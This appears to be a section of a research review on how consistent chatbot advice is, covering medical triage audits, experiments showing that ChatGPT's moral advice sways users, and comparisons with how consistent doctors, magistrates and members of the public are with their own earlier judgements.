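The study attracted attention for finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). All 64 answers were about only two conditions, diabetic ketoacidosis and an asthma attack, and 28 of the 33 errors were in the asthma case. In a separate test on four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers.

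Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the error rate depends heavily on the answer format. They gave six models the basic variant of each vignette twice in each of the three formats below. They used the API because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

| How the models received and answered the emergency cases | Urgency underestimated |
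|---|---|
| Original text, choosing one of four letters | 17% |
| Text rewritten in a patient's style, answering freely | 50% |
| The same rewritten text, choosing a letter | 21% |

When the models answered freely, many recommended prompt care and gave a condition for going to the emergency department. For the diabetic patient whose text contained no test results, they typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. AI judges generally classified this as care within 24 to 48 hours, which counted as an error. A model forced to choose one lettered option cannot give such a conditional plan. But the models generated new answers for each format, so some of the difference between formats may reflect a real change in their advice.

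Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested their own version of the asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered answer, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The model would have appeared perfectly consistent if they had repeated the question in only one format.

The original study also shows the risk of testing only one version of a case. For the asthma case without test results, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in only one of the 16 variants. According to the released data that Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined, this was the basic variant, a white man with no comment from friends and no obstacle to care. A study that used only that variant would have recorded a correct answer. Because each variant was run only once, it is impossible to tell whether the added details caused the other 15 answers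 or the correct one was due to chance.

It is also uncertain how many of those 15 answers were mistakes. A physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma case required the emergency department.

### When people describe the symptoms themselves

In all these audits, the chatbots received complete questions prepared in advance, whereas people with a real problem have to decide what to mention and how to phrase it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

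The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source they normally would at home. Participants with a chatbot could ask as many questions as they liked. The researchers built their own chat page and connected it to the models through APIs, so the study shows how the public writes to a chatbot but not how the consumer apps respond.

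In one scenario, the patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Two participants described the symptoms to GPT-4o and received opposite advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to seek emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and advised resting in a dark, quiet room, which could be fatal for someone with such a bleed.

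#### Why this is not identical repetition

The difference in wording between the two messages may have been medically important. A severe headache that starts suddenly is a recognised warning sign of this kind of bleed, and the second message did not say that the headache was sudden. The case therefore does not meet the usual standard for a rewording test either, because the messages differed in the facts that should decide the answer.

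Chance may also have played a part, since GPT-4o might have given the first participant different advice if they had sent the same message again. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to send each message many times in fresh sessions, then add "suddenly" to the second message and repeat the test. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that the reason for the change is unknown.

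The advice to the second participant was still unsafe. That person had the same scenario as everyone else assigned to it but did not know which detail mattered. A doctor would probably have asked how quickly the headache began. Consistent answers to identical messages would not have protected a patient who left out that detail.

#### Complete cases, real people and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also gave each complete scenario directly to each model 60 times. GPT-4o chose the correct course of action in 64.7% of these runs, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Participants who used the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

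Missing information was one reason for the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also did not always follow the chatbots' correct suggestions.

Researchers sometimes use another AI model to play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues also ran ten of these simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. The human participants' results varied more. An audit that relies on simulated patients may therefore make chatbot advice look more consistent than it would be for the public.

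### Press tests

Journalists have also found contradictory answers by repeating questions to public chatbots. Like case reports, their tests show that contradictions can happen but not how often. Contradictions are more likely to be published, since identical answers may not make a story.

New York City set up a chatbot called MyCity to advise business owners. When the news site The Markup asked it whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, it said no. When Quartz asked the same question, it said yes. The second answer was right, apart from some exceptions, because the city bans discrimination based on a tenant's lawful source of income.

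A landlord who relied on the first answer could have broken the law. But two answers are too few to estimate how often MyCity got this question wrong, and the city could have changed the chatbot between the tests. The Markup (2026) reported in January that Mayor Mamdani planned to shut the chatbot down, although the city had not set a date.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a columnist connected ten years of measurements to ChatGPT Health and asked for a heart health grade. The first grade was an F. It rose to a D after the columnist added medical records, which is not evidence of inconsistency because ChatGPT had new information. But when the columnist repeated the question several times, the grade varied between F and B. Claude's grades for the same person varied less, from C to B−.

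The columnist's doctor said the risk of a heart attack was very low. ChatGPT did not always retain the columnist's age and gender between conversations or use the recent blood tests. These lapses suggest that different runs may have relied on different parts of the data. Pu and colleagues excluded this source of variation by not connecting any records.

OpenAI said it could not reproduce such large swings, but added that ChatGPT might weigh the connected data differently between conversations. The column omits how many times the question was repeated and how often each grade appeared. Outside researchers cannot repeat the test exactly without the columnist's private health records.

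## Experiments on people who receive the advice

Inconsistent advice matters more if people follow it, so researchers have shown chatbot answers to volunteers and recorded what they decided. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran one of the earliest of these experiments, reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation for each prompt. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it, and they kept three of each.

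A week later, they recruited US residents online for a five-minute survey. Each participant read one of the six answers and then judged either the switch version of the trolley problem, which involves diverting the trolley, or the bridge version, which involves pushing a stranger into its path. Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot", while others read the same text attributed to a moral advisor. The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, three versions of the answer for each direction, and two named sources.

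### How much the advice changed judgements

Participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice after reading advice in favour of it, in both dilemmas and with both sources. The table gives the test statistic z, which is the size of the effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Chance alone rarely produces a z above 2.

| Dilemma | Named source | Effect of the advice |
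|---|---|---|
| Switch | ChatGPT | z = 3.76, p < 0.001 |
| Switch | Moral advisor | z = 3.74, p < 0.001 |
| Bridge | ChatGPT | z = 5.37, p < 0.001 |
| Bridge | Moral advisor | z = 9.94, p < 0.001 |

In the bridge dilemma, the majority's judgment changed with the advice. A follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports that when participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for the sacrifice and 25% after reading one against it. With the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%.

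Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not they named ChatGPT. This fits the switch dilemma, where the difference between the two sources was negligible (z = 0.49, p = 0.622). In the bridge dilemma, the gap between the two directions of advice was 38 percentage points with ChatGPT and 55 with the moral advisor, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (z = −1.93, p = 0.054). Naming ChatGPT did not remove its influence but may have weakened it.

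The researchers also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said they would. Only 67% thought the other participants would have done so, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

The 80% figure does not by itself prove that people failed to notice the influence. Suppose that, without advice, 44% of people would approve of pushing the stranger. If the advice changed the minds of 19% of each group, approval would be 63% among those advised to push and 25% among those advised not to, as in the ChatGPT groups. The other 81% could truthfully say that the advice had made no difference.

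The judgements that participants said they would have made without the advice are better evidence. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, these imagined judgements should have been about the same in every group. In all four comparisons, however, they followed the advice that each group had read (p < 0.01). The effect was smaller than in the actual judgements only for the moral advisor in the bridge dilemma. Participants therefore seem to have underestimated the advice's influence, although some may have wanted to appear consistent.

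### Who was left out

The results come from only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited (41%). Krügel and colleagues excluded anyone who could not correctly identify both the source and the direction of the advice in questions at the end. They had announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the result. But it probably makes the influence look stronger than it would be among all readers, because people who did not take in the advice had little chance of being influenced by it. If the advice had no effect on the people excluded, the 38-point gap in the bridge dilemma would shrink to about 16 points across everyone recruited.

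The rule could also have distorted the comparison among those who remained. People who followed the advice may remember its direction better than people who rejected it, in which case the rule would have removed more of those who rejected it.

The experiment also lacked a control group that received no advice. It shows that advice for and against the sacrifice led to different judgements, but without that group it can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice raised approval, the arguments against it lowered approval, or both.

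### Influence is not evidence of inconsistency

The paper's title combines two findings that rest on very different evidence. A randomised experiment with hundreds of people supports the finding that the advice influences users. The finding that the advice is inconsistent rests on ChatGPT having produced at least three answers on each side. The researchers chose the even split among the six answers, and they do not report how many times they asked or how often each verdict appeared, so the paper does not show how often ChatGPT contradicted itself.

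The prompts also differed in wording. One was "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" Another asked what the right thing to do would be if the user had to choose between letting five people die and sacrificing another person. The comparison was therefore an informal test of rewording rather than of identical repetition, and the contradiction could have come from the wording, chance or both. Pfeffer and colleagues later measured the variation properly by putting identical dilemmas to newer models 1,000 times each.

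Neither of these prompts mentioned a switch or a bridge, so participants in the bridge condition read general arguments about sacrificing one person for five. ChatGPT might have answered differently if asked about pushing someone to their death. In Pfeffer and colleagues' test, GPT-4o often approved of pulling the lever but never of pushing the man.

Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody in the experiment experienced any inconsistency. The results would have been the same if ChatGPT had always opposed the sacrifice and a person had written the three answers in favour. The inconsistency matters for users as a group, because if a chatbot's verdict depends on chance or on a small change in wording, and people tend to follow it, chance or wording will partly determine what they come to believe.

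### A Japanese study with a no-advice group

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a comparison group of 111 people in Japan, who made several decisions without advice in January 2024. In February, another 1,814 people each made one of four decisions after reading a recommendation attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. Two were the switch and bridge dilemmas. The third was a choice between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. In the fourth, participants imagined that they needed urgent surgery for a tumour and chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30.

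For each decision, Ikeda compared one group that received no advice, two that received opposite advice from ChatGPT and two that received opposite advice from an expert. The chi-square statistic measures how far the groups' answers differ from those expected if the advice had no effect.

| Decision | Without advice | Difference among the five groups | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 50.5% approved of the sacrifice | χ² = 39.2, p < 0.001 | Answers followed the advice |
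| Bridge dilemma | 22.5% approved of the sacrifice | χ² = 4.8, p = 0.306 | No detectable effect |
| Money now or later | 50.5% took the money now | χ² = 21.0, p < 0.001 | Answers followed the advice, except when ChatGPT recommended taking the money now |
| Choice of surgeon | 21.6% chose the man | χ² = 69.9, p < 0.001 | Advice for the man had an effect, but advice for the woman changed little |

The bridge result conflicts with the American experiment, in which the advice reversed the majority opinion. With about 113 people in each of Ikeda's groups, a 38-point gap would have been easy to detect. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may not overcome people's strong aversion to pushing someone, and that Japanese participants may be especially resistant to such arguments. The two studies also used different texts, and Ikeda analysed the answers of all 1,814 participants, whereas Krügel and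 colleagues excluded everyone who had not registered the advice. The exclusions could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since the advice did influence Ikeda's participants in the switch dilemma.

Ikeda interprets the surgeon result as a sign that ChatGPT can reinforce gender stereotypes more easily than reduce them. A simpler explanation is that advice for the man had much more room to change people's choices. Without advice, 78% already chose the woman, who had ten more years of experience, so advice in her favour could raise that share by at most 22 points.

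The no-advice group is also an imperfect comparison. Ikeda recruited it separately, about three weeks before the main study. Its members made all four kinds of decision and completed other questionnaires, while participants in the main study made only one decision. Differences between the no-advice group and the others could reflect the timing or the length of the survey. Comparisons between opposite directions of advice do not have this problem, because Ikeda assigned the direction at random.

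Ikeda asked GPT-4 to write comments supporting each option, had eight students rate how persuasive the comments were, and selected opposing texts with similar ratings. The advice differed because Ikeda had requested both sides, so the study did not test inconsistency, despite its title. It shows how people would respond if a chatbot gave them one recommendation or the other, but not how likely a chatbot would be to give either one.

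People who said they worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to report that advice had changed their choice. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. Ikeda identified changes by asking participants what they would have chosen without the advice, a kind of self-report that seemed unreliable in the American experiment.

### Advice without reasons

Chatbots usually give reasons for their recommendations, and those reasons could be what persuades people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* tested this in May 2023 with 1,269 participants and the bridge dilemma. The researchers used two of ChatGPT's answers, one for each side, each with one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. Some participants read the advice with the argument, and others read only the advice. The advice influenced judgements in both groups.

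A recommendation can influence people even when it comes with no argument. This weakens one possible defence against inconsistent moral advice, that readers might notice when the argument for it is poor. However, the result comes from a single dilemma, the bridge version, in which the researchers had already found an unusually large effect.

By the time they published the study, they reported, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer recommended either option. Krügel and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that this would be easy, but warned that a chatbot may fail to recognise everyday moral dilemmas because they are more varied and subtle. The change is incomplete even for the trolley problem, since GPT-4o usually gave a yes or a no when Pfeffer and colleagues asked for one.

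### People who decide before they ask

In all three experiments, participants read the advice before giving their own judgement, so the researchers could not observe individuals changing their minds. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked for a judgement first. They tested 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Participants rated how appropriate the sacrifice was on a six-point scale. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite side, read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

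About a third switched sides, 32.3% in the switch dilemma and 36.9% in the bridge dilemma.

| Group | Switched sides, switch dilemma | Switched sides, bridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Older adults | 39.2% | 40.5% |

The difference between the age groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse their first judgement. In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in their first judgement were also more likely to reverse it. As in Ikeda's study, trust in AI did not predict who would change their mind.

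The bridge result casts some doubt on the idea that Japanese participants are particularly resistant to arguments about pushing someone. But the study had no comparison group that judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument, and none that read a counterargument attributed to a person. Some participants might have changed their answer anyway, particularly those near the middle of the scale, where a move from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal. An experimenter also reminded each participant of their first answer before showing them the counterargument, which may have added pressure to reconsider.

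The researchers had prepared arguments on both sides so that ChatGPT could contradict every participant. Participants learned this only at the end. The researchers could usefully have asked for a third judgement after telling participants that the same chatbot had also argued for their original position.

### Consistent advice also changes people

Krügel and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT could improve people's moral judgement if its advice were consistent. Consistency alone would not guarantee this. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other from utilitarianism, which favours the action that produces the most overall well-being.

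In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot. The researchers used the pattern of answers to calculate separate scores for deontological and utilitarian leanings.

Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. The table shows the difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

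| Leaning | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The effect was still clear after two weeks, though the deontological group had partly returned to its earlier position. Participants saw the same 20 dilemmas in every session, so some may have remembered their previous answers. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this.

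A chatbot with a fixed moral position therefore still influences people, even though its advice no longer depends on chance. If it gives everyone the same recommendation, it could move many people in the same direction, a concern Chandak and colleagues raised about stable answers to medical dilemmas. Inconsistent advice would push people in different directions, so its effects might partly cancel out in a survey of public opinion. The answer each person happened to get could still influence them.

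These experiments all concern moral judgements, mostly about trolley problems. People may respond differently to advice about their own health, which they can check against their symptoms and where they have more to lose. In Bean and colleagues' study of medical scenarios, for example, participants did not always follow a chatbot's correct suggestions.

### When people notice a contradiction

Krügel and colleagues suggested that users could protect themselves by asking a chatbot for alternative arguments. This would help only if seeing conflicting arguments makes people more careful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual questions. In some sessions, ChatGPT changed its answer when a participant asked again or challenged it.

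Participants who noticed that ChatGPT's answers had changed often asked more questions. One asked whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant checked the details in three more exchanges and reached the correct answer. Another participant said that such changes made ChatGPT less trustworthy. Some participants became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer, but that confidence could be misplaced, because a model may repeat a mistake in every run.

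In a larger experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Three of the 12 explanations the researchers prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

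Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and with 69.7% when it contradicted itself (p = 0.002).

The comparison is limited because Kim and colleagues did not add or remove the contradictions themselves. These occurred naturally in the explanations for three questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less plausible for other reasons. The contradictions also appeared within a single response, where an attentive reader could find them. A chatbot that would give a different verdict in another run may still show the reader a coherent answer.

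#### Two or three answers side by side

Another online experiment came closer to showing people the results of repeated runs. The researchers asked 252 people in the US and the UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages that they believed came from an AI assistant. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The researchers had edited ChatGPT's text so that the passages were otherwise similar.

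When all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people (95%) who had started with a different answer adopted the AI's answer. When three passages split 2 to 1, 38 of 54 (70%) adopted the majority answer. Seeing the passages conflict thus made people more willing to keep their own view. It also lowered their opinion of the AI's abilities and improved their scores on questions about what they had read.

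However, following the majority of passages sometimes led people to the wrong answer. Sixteen people correctly named the United Kingdom, then read two passages supporting Germany and one supporting the United Kingdom. Eleven of them switched to Germany. One participant, who had also seen two passages supporting Germany, said the repetition had made them confident.

Compared with reading a single passage, reading two improved comprehension and reading three reduced it, perhaps because people read less carefully when they had more text. The researchers recommend showing two answers when a model is not very accurate and one when it is right more than about 90% of the time. This recommendation is based on one factual question and could not be applied to judgement questions.

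#### Panels of AI advisors

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisors with 348 participants. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, based on details such as age, previous offences and the current charge. The other tasks concerned people's incomes and speed dating. Participants made a prediction, read each advisor's prediction and explanation, and then predicted again.

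The advisors were simple statistical models rather than chatbots, although GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each was right on 35 of 50 test cases, but they made different mistakes, much like repeated runs of one chatbot.

Small panels made participants more accurate than a single advisor did, but larger panels brought no further gain. If the advisors' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three advisors and 84% with five. The researchers had trained all the advisors on the same data, so the advisors' errors were probably related.

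Participants relied too heavily on the advice when the advisors largely agreed. One dissenting advisor reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement caused confusion and made people worse at judging when to rely on the advice. The level of agreement depended on the case and was not assigned at random, so cases that divided the advisors may also have been harder for people.

Agreement can still be useful evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI agents and could revise their answers. In one analysis of 682 cases, teams relied on agreement between the agents in 375, and their final answer was right in all 375. But agreement between separate agents may be stronger evidence than agreement between runs of the same chatbot, which share the same training and are therefore likely to repeat the same errors.

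Of these experiments, the reoffending task is the closest to a legal decision, but it involves a prediction rather than advice about someone's rights. No one appears to have published an experiment in which people receive conflicting medical or legal advice from repeated runs of one chatbot and then decide what to do.

#### Choosing between conflicting moral advice

There is some evidence about which moral advice people prefer when they can see that the advice conflicts. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people complete a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that matched the participant's values and gave matching reasons. The second recommended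 the same option for reasons the participant valued less. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

Participants most often wanted to ask the third advisor (40% of choices), followed by the first (about 31%) and the second (about 29%). They did not simply look for confirmation of the decision their values seemed to favour. This could be encouraging, since people who see two opposing answers may be willing to consider both.

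However, the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the other option. The study also measured which advisor people wanted to consult, not whether the advice changed their judgement. Because the conflicting recommendations came from three separate advisors, participants could treat them as different points of view. If one chatbot had given both recommendations in response to the same question, participants might have trusted neither.

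## Are human professionals more consistent?

Human advisers also contradict one another. Judges had dissented in all 500 of the appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, and doctors are known to differ on the hospital cases that Landon and colleagues used. One could therefore reasonably object that chatbots may be no less consistent than the professionals people would otherwise ask.

However, these examples show different people disagreeing. The closest human equivalent to a chatbot giving two answers to an identical question is one doctor judging the same case twice and deciding differently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), an analysis of doctors' disagreements about chatbots' health answers, calls this "occasion noise". The analysis left 81.8% of the variation unexplained and could not separate occasion noise from stable differences between doctors, which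 would require showing the same doctor the same case twice.

### Twenty-one cancer centres and four models

The most direct comparison of repeated runs with professionals concerns soft tissue sarcomas, a rare group of cancers. In an earlier study, tumour boards (teams of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists) at 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria each recommended treatment for the same five patients. In *The imitation game*, Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025) gave these five cases to four models in February 2025. They ran each case 21 times per model to match the number of centres, using a fresh session each time. They prompted each model to act as a panel of at least five German sarcoma experts.

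The table shows the modal share for each case.

| Case | 21 centres | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Groin | 14.3% | 100% | 100% | 47.6% | 38.1% |
| 2. Shoulder blade | 61.9% | 100% | 61.9% | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| 3. Back of the abdomen, recurrent | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 42.9% | 66.7% |
| 4. Back of the abdomen, low-grade | 52.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
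| 5. Back of the knee | 9.5% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 47.6% |
| Median | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

(The published table swaps Claude and Llama in case 2. The figures here follow the detailed results.)

In case 5, the centres proposed 18 different plans, and no more than two centres chose the same one. Some of these differences were small, because the same treatments in a different order counted as a different plan. When Li and colleagues ignored whether a treatment came before or after surgery, agreement among the centres rose from 14% to 48% in case 1 and from 10% to 33% in case 5.

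#### Why the columns are not comparable

The centres' column measures disagreement among 21 teams, while each of the other columns measures how much one model's own answers vary. Each centre, like each of the 25 physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study, might have given the same answer every time. This is quite possible because Li and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to local conventions, which would lead a centre to make the same choice again.

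It would be fairer to compare the 21 centres with 21 different models. Even the four models in the study disagreed a good deal. Their most common plans were all the same only in case 4, and all different in case 2.

The comparison does show whether two patients with the same tumour would get the same plan. For case 5, two centres picked at random would agree only about 1% of the time, whereas Claude gave the same plan in every run. Differences between centres matter as much to patients as changes of mind within one centre, but they can't show whether professionals are less consistent with themselves than chatbots are.

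The models' results are not fully comparable with each other either. Li and colleagues ran Llama on their own computer and Claude through its API, both at temperature zero. They used o1 on ChatGPT's website, where users cannot set the temperature. They ran DeepSeek-R1 through an app called Chatbox, which also extracted information from the scans because the model could not process images. They set the temperature to zero in Chatbox, but DeepSeek's reasoning model reportedly ignores that setting. Llama and Claude were the two most consistent models and also the two that most clearly ran at temperature zero, so the ranking may partly reflect the settings.

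#### A plan that no centre chose

In case 1, Claude recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery in all 21 runs. None of the 21 centres chose this plan. The largest group, three centres, recommended chemotherapy with regional hyperthermia (heating the area around the tumour), then surgery, then radiotherapy. No model proposed this plan in any run. Even after similar plans were grouped, Claude's plan matched no centre's, because no centre recommended only surgery and radiotherapy.

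Claude's plan was not necessarily wrong. The case has no agreed correct answer, the centres disagreed widely, and they had complete scans while the models received only a few images. But asking Claude again would have produced the same plan without revealing that no specialist centre supported it. Claude was equally consistent in cases 2, 3 and 4, where its plan matched the centres' most common choice.

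The models also had to name the best alternative treatment. For the tumour behind the knee, DeepSeek-R1 named amputation in 18 of 21 runs, although under the German guideline, doctors should explore every limb-saving option first.

#### Similar comparisons in newer studies

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models varied less than physicians. The median standard deviation of the ratings was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models and 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians, depending on the patient and the length of the visit. The physicians' figures again measure differences between individual physicians.

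*Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (2026), a study of gynaecological cancers, reports how closely two raters agreed when they assessed recommendations from a tumour board and from ChatGPT-5. Kappa was 0.761 for the board's recommendations and 0.814 for ChatGPT-5's. Because these values measure agreement between the raters, they don't show whether the board or ChatGPT-5 gave more consistent advice. ChatGPT-5's recommendations were fully consistent in only 90 of 242 cases (37.2%). When they varied, the difference most often concerned drug treatment or surgery.

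### People who judge the same dilemma twice

Consistency is harder to test in people than in chatbots, because people may remember their first answer. Someone who recognises a case can repeat the earlier decision without thinking it through again, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A longer gap between tests reduces this problem but gives people more time to learn something or change their views.

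Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, almost all from the UK, to judge six dilemmas in which one person could be sacrificed to save five. Participants judged the dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories less likely to be recognised. On average, 14% of judgements crossed the midpoint of a seven-point scale, ranging from 8% to 20% by dilemma, and 54% of participants reversed at least one judgement.

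Most of these reversals do not seem to come from careful reconsideration. At a third session, participants who had already changed their answers were more likely to do so again. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

One of the six dilemmas was the footbridge problem, which Pfeffer and colleagues also gave to GPT-4o and o1-mini. If "for", "against" and "neither" count as separate answers, 22% of people changed their answer between the first two sessions and about 15% between the second and third. Two runs of GPT-4o differed 20% of the time, and two runs of o1-mini differed 69% of the time. On this dilemma, GPT-4o was about as consistent as the participants, and o1-mini was much less consistent. The comparison is rough because the models' categories included evasions and refusals,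 and because people may have remembered their earlier answers.

#### Up to 20 answers from one person

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used a design closer to that of the chatbot studies. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, each session contained 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to notice.

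On average, the 52 participants gave their most common answer at least 99% of the time on the three choices designed to be easy and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Based on the published averages and spreads, two answers by the same person to a controversial choice would differ about a fifth of the time. Only five participants never changed their answer to any of the six choices.

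On the controversial choices, participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer, and they changed their answers more often when they appeared to give the two patients similar priority. Carelessness therefore does not seem to explain the changes.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar results. Among 404 people who completed three to five sessions, answers to repeated kidney choices changed 6% to 20% of the time on average. Participants in all three studies were members of the public, so the results may not apply to clinical ethicists, clergy or others who give moral advice professionally.

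### Clinicians who see a case again

Clinicians' consistency depends heavily on the kind of case. According to a summary in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-examined breast samples after six months agreed with their own earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. They agreed for only 53% of samples with atypia, which is benign tissue with abnormal features.

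In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), three doctors judged whether a model's suggested diagnoses were right. When they saw 131 of the cases again more than a month later, in a different order, they gave the same answer 93% to 98% of the time. Accepting or rejecting a suggested diagnosis is probably easier to do consistently than choosing a treatment.

Treatment and referral decisions were less stable. In *A computed tomography based survey study investigating the agreement of the therapeutic strategy for fragility fractures of the pelvis*, clinicians decided three times whether to operate on the same patients. Their agreement with their own earlier decisions, measured by kappa, was 0.58 for experienced clinicians and 0.51 for inexperienced ones. In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability of a 4-point cervical artery dissection diagnostic decision support tool*, five raters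 decided twice whether to refer each of 40 patients with a possible tear in a neck artery. They repeated 75% to 98% of their decisions using a scoring tool, which may have made them more consistent.

At the low extreme, nine surgeons looked twice for signs of halted bone growth in 39 children with fractures. *Inter-rater and Intra-rater Reliability in the Radiographic Diagnosis of Growth Arrest* reports that their agreement was no better than chance, with an average kappa of −0.05.

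Agreement may also depend on the time between readings. *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis* compared three sets of readings of the same breast ultrasound images. Kappa was 0.77 for readings one month apart, 0.66 for two months and 0.56 for three. Fading memory of the images or a gradual change in how readers interpreted them could explain this pattern. With only three sets, one unusual set could also account for much of the decline.

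### Magistrates who decide the same bail case twice

In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) tested 81 English magistrates on 27 fictional bail cases. The magistrates chose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions and custody for each defendant. Seven cases appeared again at the end of the booklet with only the defendant's name changed.

Only 29 magistrates (36%) were perfectly consistent on the repeated cases, and the average kappa was 0.69. If every repeated decision had the same chance of changing, that chance would be about 14%. The rate could well be higher for cases seen weeks apart, because the magistrates had judged the originals only pages earlier and some may have recognised them.

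These results also show that disagreement between people can be a misleading measure of inconsistency within one person. On average, 31.4% of the magistrates departed from the most common decision on a case. This average and its spread across cases imply that two magistrates picked at random would have disagreed at least 39% of the time, nearly three times the rate at which individual magistrates seem to have changed their own decisions.

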